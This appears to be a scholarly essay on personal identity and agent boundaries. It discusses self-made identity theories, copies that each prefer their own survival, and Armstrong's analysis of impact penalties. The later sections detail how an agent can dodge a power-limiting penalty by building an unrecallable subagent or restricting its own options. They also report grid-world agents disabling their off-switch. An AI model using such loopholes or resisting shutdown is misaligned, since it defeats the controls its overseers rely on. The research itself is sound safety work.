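Kovacs, in *Self-made People* (2016), gives attitudes a smaller role. He starts from a puzzle about parts. Wherever you are, there is also an object made up of all of you except your nose. This "nose-complement" contains your brain, so it seems to think whatever you think. Why, then, is your thought "I have a nose" a true thought about you and not a false one about the nose-complement? His answer has four premises:

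1. Many overlapping objects contain your brain, and they exist whatever you believe.
2. More than one of them could be what "I" refers to.
3. "I" is like "here", which covers a larger or smaller area depending partly on what the speaker has in mind. "The cup is here" is true if the speaker means the room and not only the chair.
4. "I" refers to the candidate that makes most of the thinker's beliefs about "I" true, leaving out beliefs that rest on ignorance of other facts.

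So on Kovacs's view, you are, within limits, what you think you are. Some people believe that one of their healthy legs is not part of them, although they can see and feel it. Kovacs accepts that they are right, because "I" in their thoughts refers to the whole body except the leg.

Mara can't become Tom by identifying with him. Any candidate for her "I" must contain the parts that produce her thoughts, and Tom doesn't contain her brain. The two of them together do, but Kovacs suggests that we could reasonably require a person to have more physical or mental unity than two people have.

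Kovacs, in *Diachronic Self-making*, extends the view to survival over time. He assumes that any collection of matter at different times makes up an object. One such object consists of Mara until tonight and Tom afterwards. It contains Mara's brain now, and it would make her belief "I will be alive tomorrow" true. Kovacs prefers to exclude candidates with too large a break in space and time or in psychology, which would rule out this one, but he doesn't argue for that particular limit. Without any limit, Mara could survive by believing that she would, though caring about Tom would not be enough by itself.

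Some cases fall within the limit, including teletransportation. A teletransporter records a traveller's body and mind, destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. According to Kovacs, someone who enters it will survive if they expect to travel, but not if they expect to die.

Suppose a woman enters the machine expecting to die, and the person who comes out thinks "I made it". Kovacs says that both are right. Before the journey, "I" referred to an object that ends in the machine, and afterwards it refers to one that continues through it. The change of belief doesn't make either object last longer. If the woman had talked herself into optimism beforehand, "I" would have referred to the longer-lasting object, but the one she used to call "I" would still have ended in the machine, so she would have gained nothing if her goal was about that object.

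Attitudes could also narrow the self. Kovacs considers a man who committed a terrible crime but now believes he didn't. If he still hides from the police and feels that he owes the victims something, his beliefs taken together fit the criminal best, so he is deceiving himself. But if he disowns the crime so completely that he goes to the police as a witness, "I" may no longer refer to anyone who committed it. Kovacs expects self-deception to be more common, so a person would not be cleared of a crime just by deciding "that wasn't me".

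### Practices and shared plans

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, think that choosing what "I" refers to leaves the persons themselves unaffected by convention. They argue for something stronger:

1. A nation consists of a territory, some people and certain conventions. Without the conventions, there would be people living on land but no nation.
2. A person similarly consists of a conscious being and certain practices, such as planning, anticipating and taking a special interest in particular future beings.
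3. A human with none of these practices, who took no interest in any future being as its own future, would be conscious but would not be a person.
4. A person survives if the future being that the practices single out exists.

If the practices had been different, people would have survived different events. In this sense the practices are part of the person, so changing them would change who actually survives.

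Braddon-Mitchell and Miller regard it as more or less settled that people have no such concern for future beings who continue neither their body nor their mind. Mara is an exception, but nearly everyone else shares this practice, so she still doesn't survive. Practice is unsettled only in cases like teletransportation, where the mind continues and the body doesn't. Mara couldn't change the practice by decree either. If a law declared that brown-haired people were not persons, those people would go on planning and hoping as before, and stopping them would take massive intervention. Some of these practices may even be built into the human brain.

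Their later paper, *Conativism about Personal Identity*, makes personal identity depend more on an individual's desires. Martha expects to survive teletransportation and Phyllida doesn't, though they agree about everything the machine does. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think both can be right about their own survival, because each cares about a different link between her present and her future. But they require the link to be "appropriate", and Mara's case depends on what counts as appropriate. If any link were allowed, Mara could survive by caring about whoever was born on her birthday.

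Longenecker argues in *Community-Made Selves* that an individual's attitudes alone don't settle the matter. He imagines Orin, who comes from a community that regards teletransportation as death and moves to one that regards it as travel. Somebody teletransports him to hospital while he is unconscious. The man who wakes up calls himself Jurgen and tells people that he is less than a year old and never went to school. When his friend Seika finds out why, she can reasonably ask him to stop telling employers this. Longenecker thinks they have to negotiate what "I" and "you" mean when they talk to each other. Mara has nobody to negotiate with, because by the time anyone asks Tom whether he is Mara, she will be dead, and he will say no.

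For Rovane (1997), in *The Bounds of Agency*, what makes a person is a commitment to think and act as one. Rovane (2004), in *Rationality and persons*, sets out several of the claims behind this view. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Persons are beings who can reflect on their reasons and influence one another by giving reasons.
2. Rationality requires each person to achieve overall unity, for example by resolving conflicts among their own beliefs and aims.
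3. A person therefore exists wherever a set of thoughts and actions involves a commitment to that kind of unity.
4. Such a set can fit inside part of one human life or extend across several.

It follows that several people could form one group person, and that one human being could contain more than one person.

Mara's concern for Tom isn't enough here, because he doesn't deliberate with her. If they had spent twenty years running a school together, pooling their knowledge and making every decision as one, they might have formed a group person whose thoughts were partly in Mara's head and partly in Tom's. That person might outlast Mara's body if Tom kept the project going. But it isn't clear that Mara would survive. Thoughts that belong to the group no longer belong to a separate, human-sized person, so there might be little left of Mara to save or lose. She also can't create this kind of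 unity alone tonight, because it takes years of work by both of them.

### Bodies, memories and concern

On two widely held views, Mara's concern doesn't affect whether she survives. Animalism, as Denis Robinson defines it, is the view that people are literally identical with members of the species *Homo sapiens*. On this view, Mara is an animal that dies tonight, and Tom is a different animal. Psychological theories require causal connections between earlier and later mental states, as Parfit's relation R does. Tom's memories and intentions don't come from Mara's, so she doesn't survive on these theories either.

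| What determines survival | Does Mara survive as Tom? | What would it take? |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests she identifies with | Yes, if her concern is deep enough | A lasting disposition |
| What best fits her beliefs about "I" | No | Fitting beliefs and enough continuity |
| Practices of self-concern | No, given present practices | A slow change in those practices |
| A commitment to think and act as one | No | Years of joint deliberation, and perhaps not even then |
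| Being the same animal | No | Nothing could do it |
| Psychological continuity | No | Tom's mind would have to come from hers |

These views also explain what Mara seems to be missing. She dreads Tom's dental appointment, but she won't feel the drill. Otsuka agrees with Parfit and others that it would be rational to anticipate a replica's experiences if the right causal relations connect one's mind to the replica's. However much Mara cares about Tom, caring doesn't create those relations.

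Braddon-Mitchell and Miller would reply that she isn't missing any further fact, because a list of all the similarities, causes and social ties between two people, along with their attitudes, includes everything that could be relevant. This is a good reply in Martha's case, because she and Phyllida agree that a causal chain runs through the machine and disagree only about whether to care about it. It is weaker in Mara's case, because the causes on the list don't include a chain from her mind to Tom's.

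Bělohrad (2015), in *Subjective Theories of Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, complains that philosophers who tie identity to attitudes don't make clear what they mean by "personal identity". The complaint applies here because "Mara survives" could mean only that someone she identifies with will be alive. In that sense she does survive, but this isn't what people facing death usually hope for.

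### How cheap is survival?

If changing whom one cares about were enough to change who one is, anyone could put off death by coming to care about somebody younger, and a murderer could escape guilt by ceasing to care about his past. Each of these views makes survival harder to achieve, whether by requiring a deep disposition, limiting what can count as "I", or relying on practices that change slowly.

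Luper objects that if surviving death requires complete impartiality, nearly everyone falls short, so ordinary decent people would share the fate of evildoers. Johnston replied that he meant to show only that good people need not be discouraged by death and face it better off than the self-absorbed, not that goodness and reward coincide.

Motive is also a problem. If Mara takes an interest in Tom to escape death, she is still looking after herself and using him as the means. She can't sincerely adopt the necessary disposition in order to save herself. But an agent able to rewrite its own concerns could get around this, because it would be sincere after the change. A limit on who counts as a candidate would still stop it.

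Many parents care about a child as much as about themselves, and they still expect to die. Johnston could say that they care about the child as somebody else, whereas an extremely good person takes other people's interests as her own. But then we have to explain what "as her own" means without assuming that we already know who she is.

Merricks, in *Realism about Personal Identity Over Time* (2001), rejects the idea that a person's survival is ever a matter of convention. As Braddon-Mitchell and Miller report his objection, such views are circular because persons must exist before they can set up conventions, so conventions can't be part of what makes them persons. They reply that the basic practices came before persons. Squirrels store nuts for the winter, and apes plausibly take an interest in their own future. The practices and persons could have developed together from early forms into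 full ones.

That explains how there could have been a first person. For Mara, the question is what it means to care about Tom "as herself". We could describe her attitude by its effects, such as saving money for him and wincing at his injuries, and attribute it to Mara as she is today, without assuming anything about how long she lasts. This probably avoids the circularity, but the same description also fits a parent's attitude toward a child.

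### Two claims to one body

If Mara survives as Tom, she has a claim to a body that Tom already has. If another dying patient also comes to identify with him, three people will have a claim to that body.

Johnston allows this sort of sharing. According to the publisher's summary of his book, a good person acquires a new face whenever a baby is born, and those babies are presumably separate people. In that case, Tom's body would belong to Tom and also be one of the places where Mara lives on. Kovacs also allows more than one person to share a body at once, though he doesn't allow Mara to join Tom. He thinks people can still know who they are, because each thought about "I" refers to the object that best fits the thinker's beliefs.

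This view raises a moral problem, because if a short-lived person can share your body, an afternoon of tedious work might take up that person's whole life. Kovacs left the problem open, and a later paper, *Self-Making and Subpeople* (2022), argues that his view of "I" helps to resolve it.

Another possible reply is that survival holds in only one direction. Kovacs cites an example of Theodore Sider's, in which a man called Mitty becomes a superhero every night. At night he remembers his days, but by day he neither remembers nor expects his nights. Sider concludes that the daytime man is the same person as the superhero, but not the other way round. This requires treating "I" as referring to a momentary stage of a person, with looser relations to other stages. Similarly, Mara might be the same person as Tom although Tom was never Mara. But Tom would then owe none of her debts and would be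 right to say that she was dead, so it is hard to see what she would have gained.

### Relabelling exact copies

Mara and Tom are at least easy to tell apart. Another argument concerns agents that can be copied exactly, and its conclusion is that goals about "me" make no sense for them:

1. Copies A and B are alike in every respect that the agent's model of the world records, except for which of them is "me".
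2. Swapping their labels gives a model that makes exactly the same predictions.
3. A coherent agent doesn't value the same course of events differently just because its labels have changed.
4. Suppose exactly one copy survives. If "I" labels that copy, "I survive" scores 1, and if "I" labels the other copy, it scores 0.
5. The goal therefore violates the third premise, and a coherent agent has to give it up.

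In symbols, the third premise is V(h) = V(π·h), where V is the value, h is a history of the world and π is any swap of labels that leaves the predictions unchanged. Similarly, a law of physics can't depend on where we put the origin of a coordinate system.

But the fourth step changes more than a label. An indexical utility u(w, c) depends on a centre as well as a world, and moving "I" from A to B moves the centre. If A survives in w, then u(w, A) = 1 and u(w, B) = 0. These are the values of one world from two centres, so they don't contradict each other. Lewis's two gods can likewise each care which of them he is. If we swap the labels consistently, in the centre as well as in the world, the value stays the same:

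u(π·w, π·c) = u(w, c)

Each copy can therefore coherently prefer its own survival, even though both agree about every fact that doesn't involve "I". Their preferences conflict, but so do those of two swimmers who each want the only lifebelt, and neither swimmer is being incoherent. The comparison with physics doesn't rule out such preferences either. "The well is forty metres from here" makes sense even though it isn't a law of nature, and the rule "each copy prefers itself" is the same whichever copy one starts from.

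A copy doesn't even need to know which one it is to have selfish goals. Suppose an operator offers to delete the copy in the left-hand room and give extra memory to the copy in the right-hand room, but only if both agree. The rooms look identical from inside. Each copy values being deleted at 0, carrying on as before at 1, and carrying on with extra memory at 3. A selfish copy that thinks it equally likely to be in either room expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 if the deal goes ahead and 1 if it doesn't, so it agrees. The other copy reasons in the same way, so the deal goes ahead and only one of them gets what it wants.

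The argument has more force before the copying, when there is one centre and both copies will continue it. "My continuation" then doesn't pick out one copy. The agent could choose the copy on the original hardware, but the goal "I survive" doesn't require this. That makes the goal incomplete rather than contradictory, and the agent can complete it by counting both copies, with equal or unequal weights. An agent that cares only about its own two successors is still selfish by any ordinary standard, though a defender of the argument might reply that it is no longer an egoist because weights have replaced "me".

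## Handing forbidden work to a subagent

An agent that claims its copies' rewards counts too much as itself. An agent under a restriction has a motive to count too little, because fewer violations are then its own. The director with the narrow boundary can have his helper delete the file and still say that he never deleted it. In *Subagents and impact measures*, a series of forum posts from 2020, Armstrong worked out this excuse in detail for a robot whose designers want to limit its power. The robot builds a second robot, which doesn't count towards the limit, and then stands still while the second robot does the work.

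### Penalising side effects

Suppose a robot has to cross a room as quickly as possible, and there is a vase on the shortest path. If its designers forgot to mention the vase, the robot will walk into it. Designers can't list everything a robot might break, so some researchers have proposed a general penalty for changing the world. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe, the robot's score at each step is

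task reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the robot walks round the vase, because breaking it would save only a little time. It still breaks eggs if its task is to make an omelette, because it can't earn that reward otherwise.

One simple choice for d is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. But a robot that has broken one vase can't get back at all, so it could break another ninety-nine at no extra cost. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use "relative reachability". Let reach(x, y) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get the world from state x to state y, and γ is the discount factor. If the agent can't get there, reach(x, y) is 0. Then:

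d(s, s′) = the average, over all states z, of max(reach(s′, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage. The formula counts only losses, so an agent that can reach more states than before receives no penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a related method called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which it isn't supposed to pursue, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best to get that reward. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

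penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent maximises its main reward minus λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), where λ is a weight and dividing by the sum removes the effect of the units.

The method relies on many goals depending on the same things. If a robot wrecks a machine in a factory, it can no longer achieve any goal that needs the machine, perhaps including the goal its designers should have given it. So a robot that preserves its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals probably also preserves its ability to pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds and found that as few as five random goals could be enough. The full version of their agent got the best result in every world. For example, it avoided pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, and it left its off-switch alone.

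This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it also limits the agent's power. When Turner and colleagues changed it to count only losses, the agent disabled the off-switch, since avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce any of the agent's abilities.

### The idle agent as a baseline

If the baseline s′ is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop anything from changing. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody can eat it.

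The "inaction baseline" is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing for the whole episode, the period over which it is scored. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end, and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

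The "stepwise inaction baseline" is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each change and has no reason to undo it. This baseline misses delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact. To catch these effects, Krakovna and colleagues also compare how the two states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. They call these imagined futures "inaction rollouts".

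Doing nothing isn't always harmless. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that is about to take a bend and will crash if it does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this research still typically uses an idle agent for comparison.

### Whose power the penalty measures

Relative reachability measures which states *this agent* could reach, and attainable utility preservation measures which rewards *this agent* could collect. Armstrong calls penalties based on these measures indexical. They give the agent a goal such as "I do not gain power", with the boundary of "I" drawn around only the agent's own possible choices.

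A penalty can also be non-indexical, so that it doesn't depend on who caused a change or could have caused it. In a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, the designers pick billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. They penalise the agent if these facts differ from what they would have been if nobody had ever switched it on. Armstrong calls this method "twenty billion questions".

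### Two buttons on a grid

The main example in Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* is a grid with a robot, A. Each turn, A can move one square, handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak or do nothing. Next to A are three parts it can assemble into a second robot, SA.

A's main reward, R₀, is 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. An auxiliary reward, R, is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The designers use R only to measure A's power. The red button does nothing, but Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot that spends too long near it might escape into the outside world.

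Let V(s) be the most R that A can expect to get from state s. A reward d turns from now is worth γᵈ, so V(s) = γᵈ if A is d steps from the red button and has no help. A starts eight steps away, so V(s) = γ⁸, or about 0.43 if γ is 0.9. A tries to maximise R₀ − ωD, where D is the penalty for a difference between V(s) and V(s′), and ω is the penalty's weight.

### Standing still

Under the stepwise baseline, s′ is the state that would have followed if A had done nothing on its last turn. If A did nothing, s and s′ are the same state, so D is zero whatever else happens on the grid. Once SA is running, A can therefore stand still forever without incurring a penalty, while SA moves freely.

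A still has to build SA without incurring a large penalty. In the grid, A assembles SA without legs and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then follow any plan A chooses. Then A attaches the legs. At every stage, A's quickest way to get R is still to walk to the red button itself, so V doesn't change and D stays at zero.

Armstrong also gives a more general method. Suppose A can build SA in one action, and SA can see what A is doing. A programs SA to take itself apart if A starts pursuing R on the next turn, and otherwise to pursue R₀. Now compare building SA with doing nothing. By definition, Q_R(s, build) is what A could get if it pursued R from the next turn onwards. But if A did that, SA would take itself apart and leave A where it would have been anyway. So

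Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, ∅)

and the penalty is zero. In fact A never pursues R, so SA never takes itself apart. The method works for any number of auxiliary rewards, as long as SA's ordinary work doesn't produce more of any of them than A could have collected alone.

Building a robot usually takes more than one action, and each could incur a penalty. Armstrong expects that a superintelligent agent could usually find a way round this, but he says this is the part of his argument most open to criticism.

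A commenter on one of the posts objected that, with inaction rollouts, A can avoid the penalty only if the subagent it builds doesn't collect any auxiliary reward. The designers could add an auxiliary reward for reaching any state except the starting one. If A did nothing, the grid would stay in its starting state, but once SA existed, it would soon move and change the state, so building SA would carry a penalty.

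Armstrong answered that this would require a general definition of a subagent, which he thinks may be impossible. The commenter replied, convincingly, that the designers only have to recognise the starting state. Armstrong's stronger answer is that designers want the agent to do something useful, so they have to set ω low enough to allow some penalty. A will then build SA if doing so incurs a smaller penalty than the other useful things it could do. That seems plausible, since A incurs no penalty once SA is running, and SA can adjust its effect on the auxiliary rewards more finely than A could with its ordinary actions.

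The rollouts do restrict SA, though. A does nothing both in the imagined futures and in reality, so it can't program SA to behave well only in the imagined futures. If the rollouts had A do anything else, SA could behave well as long as A did that and be unrestricted as soon as A did nothing. Armstrong and the commenter agree that building a subagent in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with the whole-episode one, starting from the moment A builds it.

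### The short corridor

Under the whole-episode baseline, A can't reduce the penalty to zero just by standing still. If A had never done anything, the grid would be as it was at the start, so V(s′) is always γ⁸. Suppose first that the designers penalise only gains in power:

D = max(0, V(s) − γ⁸)

A incurs no penalty as long as it stays at least eight steps from the red button. But the short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one. If ω is high, A has to use a winding corridor instead and reaches the blue button in 28 turns, for a reward of γ²⁸, or about 0.05. SA can use the short corridor and reach the blue button in 9 turns, for a reward of γ⁹, or about 0.39. So A does better by building SA, as long as building it takes fewer than 19 turns and isn't itself penalized.

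A would pay for using the short corridor because V assumes that A could drop its plans at any moment and go for the red button. The designers make no such assumption about SA. With γ at 0.9, the values are:

| Situation | V | D |
|---|---|---|
| A at its starting point | 0.43 | 0 |
| A next to the red button | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A at its starting point, SA next to the red button and deaf to orders | 0.43 | 0 |
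| A at its starting point, SA next to the red button and obedient | 0.90 | 0.47 |

SA's position counts towards A's power only if SA obeys orders, because A can then get R in one turn by shouting "go south!" A therefore benefits from giving up control over SA. This is alarming, because a penalty meant to keep a robot weak gives it a reason to build another robot that it can't call back.

The designers could add SA's power to the penalty only if they specified in advance what a subagent is and what it could do. Armstrong points out that SA could be a mindless machine that only moves east, or even a boulder. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if a boulder rolling past the red button decided to turn south, because its momentum won't let it. SA's program can rule out a turn just as firmly. Kenton and colleagues' test, which checks whether a system would adapt if its actions had different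 effects, could distinguish a boulder from a robot that adapts, but it wouldn't help here because A can build a robot that doesn't adapt.

A hasn't redrawn its boundary in the strict sense. The penalty still covers only A's own choices, as it did before SA existed, so B is the same and only w has changed. The designers drew the narrow boundary themselves when they defined V by what A could do. If they wanted to limit the power of A and everything A sets going, they wrote a narrower rule than they meant. A is like a director whose contract reads "you must not delete the file", with no mention of helpers.

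### What the subagent still can't do

The whole-episode baseline still constrains SA somewhat. Suppose the red button is in the middle of the short corridor, so SA has to step on it to get through. A could then get R just by waiting. As SA approaches the button, V rises from γ⁷ towards 1, and A's penalty grows. If ω is high, A will send SA the long way round.

Armstrong then changes the auxiliary reward R so that a robot gets it only by staying on the red button for an odd number of turns. SA can now use the short corridor if it waits on the button for one extra turn. A would be penalized for doing the same, because V is calculated as if A would try to get the reward and so step off after one turn. A's rule is therefore "do not have the power to get R", which is stricter than SA's rule, "do not get R".

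An earlier example in Armstrong's series shows why the weaker rule may not be enough. A long corridor has alcoves that permanently give any robot that enters them the ability to teleport. Nobody can reach the red button without teleporting, so A's distance from an alcove determines how much R it could expect. With a high enough penalty, A zigzags along the corridor to keep its distance from the alcoves constant. But A can also build SA and stand still while SA walks into the nearest alcove and teleports to the blue button. SA still doesn't press the red button, but it has gained the power that the penalty was meant to prevent.

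### A penalty for losing power

If the designers penalise only losses of power, D = max(0, V(s′) − V(s)). In Armstrong's layout for this case, A starts 15 steps from the red button, and the parts for SA don't include legs, so A has to give up its own to make SA mobile. A then can't reach the red button. If SA is independent and doesn't go there either, V falls from γ¹⁵ to 0, and the penalty is γ¹⁵.

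SA could keep V up for a while by heading for the red button. But R gives a reward only once, so V falls to zero permanently once SA presses that button. If SA obeys A, A can send it to the blue button without a penalty, because A could have sent it to the red one. A therefore benefits from keeping control of SA, and the two robots together are at least as able to get R as A was meant to be.

If the designers penalise gains and losses equally, as Turner and colleagues do, A has to satisfy both conditions. Suppose A has given SA its legs and the baseline is still γ⁸. A could program SA to stay within eight squares of the red button and, if A asks, to reach it in exactly eight turns. V would then equal the baseline, even though A never asks. Armstrong compares this to being penalised for any change in how much cash he could have on him. He could spend or drop his cash without penalty if he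 carried a bank card, because he could always withdraw more.

### Why the direction matters

A mathematical appendix to the series extends this beyond the grid. Let k be one of the things the penalty tracks, such as a state to reach or an auxiliary reward to collect. Let vₖ(s, [π, ρ]) be how much of it A could expect from state s if A followed the plan π and SA followed the plan ρ. A has programmed SA to respond to each plan π with a plan σ(π). The excess power of A, and of the two robots together, is

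P(A) = max over π of vₖ(s, [π, σ(π)]) − Vₖ(s′)

P(A, SA) = max over π and ρ of vₖ(s, [π, ρ]) − Vₖ(s′)

The pair could always choose σ(π) as SA's plan, so P(A, SA) is at least as large as P(A). It can be much larger, just as the director and the helper can together ensure the deletion that neither can ensure alone.

The penalty adds up w × f(P) over everything it tracks, where w is a positive weight and f turns excess power into a penalty. If f penalises only losses, it never rises as power rises. The pair has at least as much power as A, so

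D(A, SA) ≤ D(A)

By keeping A's penalty low, the designers also keep the pair's penalty low, even though their formula doesn't mention SA.

If f penalises only gains, the inequality reverses, and a low penalty for A no longer guarantees a low penalty for the pair. A's actual plan still can't give it more than P(A), which is the most A could get with any plan. The designers can therefore limit how much of k the two robots actually produce, but not how much they could produce. When SA doesn't respond to orders and is next to the red button, A's excess power is 0 and the pair's is 0.47, but neither robot presses the red button.

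Armstrong summarises the results in a table, which in plainer terms reads:

| Kind of penalty | Can a subagent neutralise it under the stepwise baseline? | Can it do so under the whole-episode baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | Yes | No |
| Indexical, against too little power | Yes | No |
| Indexical, against too much power | Yes | Mostly |

The non-indexical penalty fails under the stepwise baseline because even twenty billion questions have the same answers in s and s′ if these are the same state. Under the whole-episode baseline, the answers change if SA changes the world, and it doesn't matter which robot did it. (The stepwise column leaves out inaction rollouts, which would bring its results closer to those in the other column.)

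Armstrong concludes that a subagent undermines the spirit of attainable utility preservation much more than the spirit of relative reachability, because only attainable utility preservation tries to keep the agent from becoming powerful. This difference comes from f, and a designer could combine either f with either measure. Relative reachability may not be much safer, though, because a subagent still lets the agent gain power, as Naiff and Goel point out, and a powerful enough agent can do a great deal of damage while keeping every state reachable.

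### Escaping without a subagent

Armstrong concludes from these cases that an agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future choices, even without a subagent, because the penalty measures what the agent could do later. If A could disable its ability to turn while walking, it could go straight down the short corridor itself. It would pass the red button without being able to step on it, so V would never rise above the baseline.

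In that example, the designers measured the agent's power over the red button only as a proxy for their real aim, which was to keep robots away from that part of the grid. The penalty arguably worked, since the agent really lost that power, but it kept its other abilities and there is now a robot in the area.

Armstrong imagines an extreme case in which A is shut in a box inside SA. SA has promised to obey A in certain circumstances that will never arise, and A never says anything. The penalty formally applies to A, whose power looks normal because of the promise, while SA is in practice A with fewer restrictions.

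Naiff and Goel note that an agent could also persuade a person to do the forbidden work. A penalty defined by the agent's own possible actions applies to an independent person who has already made up his mind in the same way as it applies to SA when SA does not respond to orders.

### Turner's revised penalty

Turner accepted that agents could exploit his auxiliary rewards in this way. He gives the example of a machine that watches the agent and limits it whenever it starts to pursue the auxiliary reward. The agent could then become very powerful without showing any gain by that measure. He later proposed using the agent's own main reward, R, in place of the auxiliary rewards:

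penalty(s, a) = λ × |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

(R now means the reward the agent is supposed to pursue, which was R₀ on Armstrong's grid.) Turner reasons that an agent seeks power because power helps it achieve its own goal. Penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve that goal removes the motive. But an agent that limited its ability to get R would also do its intended work less well.

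One might worry that the agent isn't really maximising R, but R minus the penalty, and that its ability to get this could grow unnoticed. Turner answers with an inequality. Let V_R(s) be the most R the agent could get from state s, and V_pen(s) the most it could get of R minus the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so any plan yields at least as much R as it yields after the deduction. Hence, for every state,

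V_R(s) ≥ V_pen(s)

If the designers can keep V_R low, V_pen must stay low too. But the inequality doesn't show that this penalty keeps V_R low. The penalty still compares each action with doing nothing for one step, so it is zero whenever the agent does nothing, as it was on Armstrong's grid.

Armstrong also described to Turner a way to build the subagent without a penalty, though Turner credits someone named Ofer with pointing out the problem first. Suppose construction takes N turns and is close to the best way of getting R. A programs SA so that if A finishes it on time, SA first restrains A for one turn and then pursues R. If A finishes it one turn late, SA pursues R immediately. A's expected R is therefore the same whether it builds or pauses for a turn, so the penalty for building is zero. Turner broadly agreed that an agent can undermine his penalty if it can put arbitrary restrictions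 on its own future actions, but he regards this as a flaw in a particular design and would be surprised if it ruled out the whole approach.

His further changes include penalising only increases in ability and scaling the penalty differently. In the grid world with the off-switch, an agent that learned by trial and error under the original penalty disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. Under the revised penalty, it disabled the switch only if λ was 0.125 or less. This is some evidence that the revised penalty better deters an agent from avoiding shutdown, but the test doesn't involve subagents.

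Krakovna rejects penalties based on the agent's own reward. She imagines an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The pandemic doesn't make the AI any better at designing viruses, so the AI gets no penalty for it, though it would get one for reading a biology textbook. Turner had already said that he was concerned with power-seeking superintelligent agents, and that such penalties were "wildly inappropriate" for other kinds of problem. Krakovna's example still seems a serious problem for anyone who wants one penalty to prevent every kind of catastrophe.

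### From constructed cases to real agents

Armstrong worked out these cases by hand. They show what an agent could gain if it planned perfectly, knew exactly how its penalty worked and could build whatever it liked. They aren't observations of deployed systems, and he doesn't report that any trained agent found the trick by itself. Turner suggested that somebody program Armstrong's grid world as a test, and Krakovna believed Armstrong was already working on it.

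*Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a more recent study of delegation, gives a task to one language model, which can refuse it, do it, pass it on unchanged or pass on a reworded version that leaves out sensitive details. A second model receives only what the first one sends. The first model is under pressure to complete the task, for example from a deadline, but faces no impact penalty, so the study doesn't test whether a model would build a helper to escape one.

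A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* thinks the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents. The commenter asks who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. That depends on many things, including Carl's age, and the commenter expects a robust penalty to need a lot of detail about the agent's surroundings too. Turner disagrees and calls responsibility "a red herring" in measuring impact. A good enough measure of power might make it unnecessary to decide who is to blame. But on Armstrong's grid, SA's power counts as A's only if SA takes orders, and A decides that when it builds SA.

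## Rules for deciding which acts and outcomes are the agent's own

Whether a helper takes orders is only one of the things a boundary rule could depend on. Here are three simple candidates for B, the rule that takes a world and an agent and returns what counts as the agent's own:

- The last-act rule returns only what the agent does directly.
- The but-for rule returns whatever would not have happened without the agent.
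- The control rule returns whatever the agent directs or could stop.

If the director asks for the deletion and the helper obeys, the last-act rule attributes the request to the director and the deletion to the helper. The but-for rule attributes the deletion to both, because it required both the request and the keystrokes. The control rule also attributes it to both, because the director ordered the deletion and the helper could have refused.

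Copying makes it harder to decide which acts are the agent's own. Suppose the director promises the file's owner on Monday that he will keep the file until Friday. On Tuesday he has a machine copy him, leaves the copy in charge and goes on holiday. The copy remembers making the promise, but it deletes the file on Thursday.

Under the last-act rule, the director made a promise and deleted nothing. The copy deleted the file but made no promise, because it didn't exist on Monday. So the owner has lost her file, yet nobody has broken a promise to her. (On Lewis's account of fission, two people were already in the office on Monday and both of them promised, so the copy did break its word. The last-act rule needs some account of a copy's past before it can give an answer.)

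The deletion counts as the director's own too under the but-for rule, because the copy would not have existed without him. Under the control rule, that depends on whether he could have reached the copy in time.

| Is the deletion on the director's list? | Last-act rule | But-for rule | Control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| He asks and the helper obeys | No | Yes | Yes |
| He watches a colleague do it and says nothing | No | No | Yes |
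| His copy does it, and he could have phoned | No | Yes | Yes |
| His copy does it, and he couldn't have reached it | No | Yes | No |
| A burglar does it, using a key the director lost | No | Yes | No |

### How the three rules fail

Anyone bound by the last-act rule can get round a prohibition by asking somebody else to do the act. The helper can ask a junior, and the junior can write a script. If only the script touches the file, then under the rule nobody in the office has deleted it. The word "directly" is also unclear. A director who types the command himself only presses keys, and the operating system then removes the file. Most people would call the computer his tool and the helper a separate agent, but that is a judgement about boundaries, and the rule can't be applied until somebody makes it.

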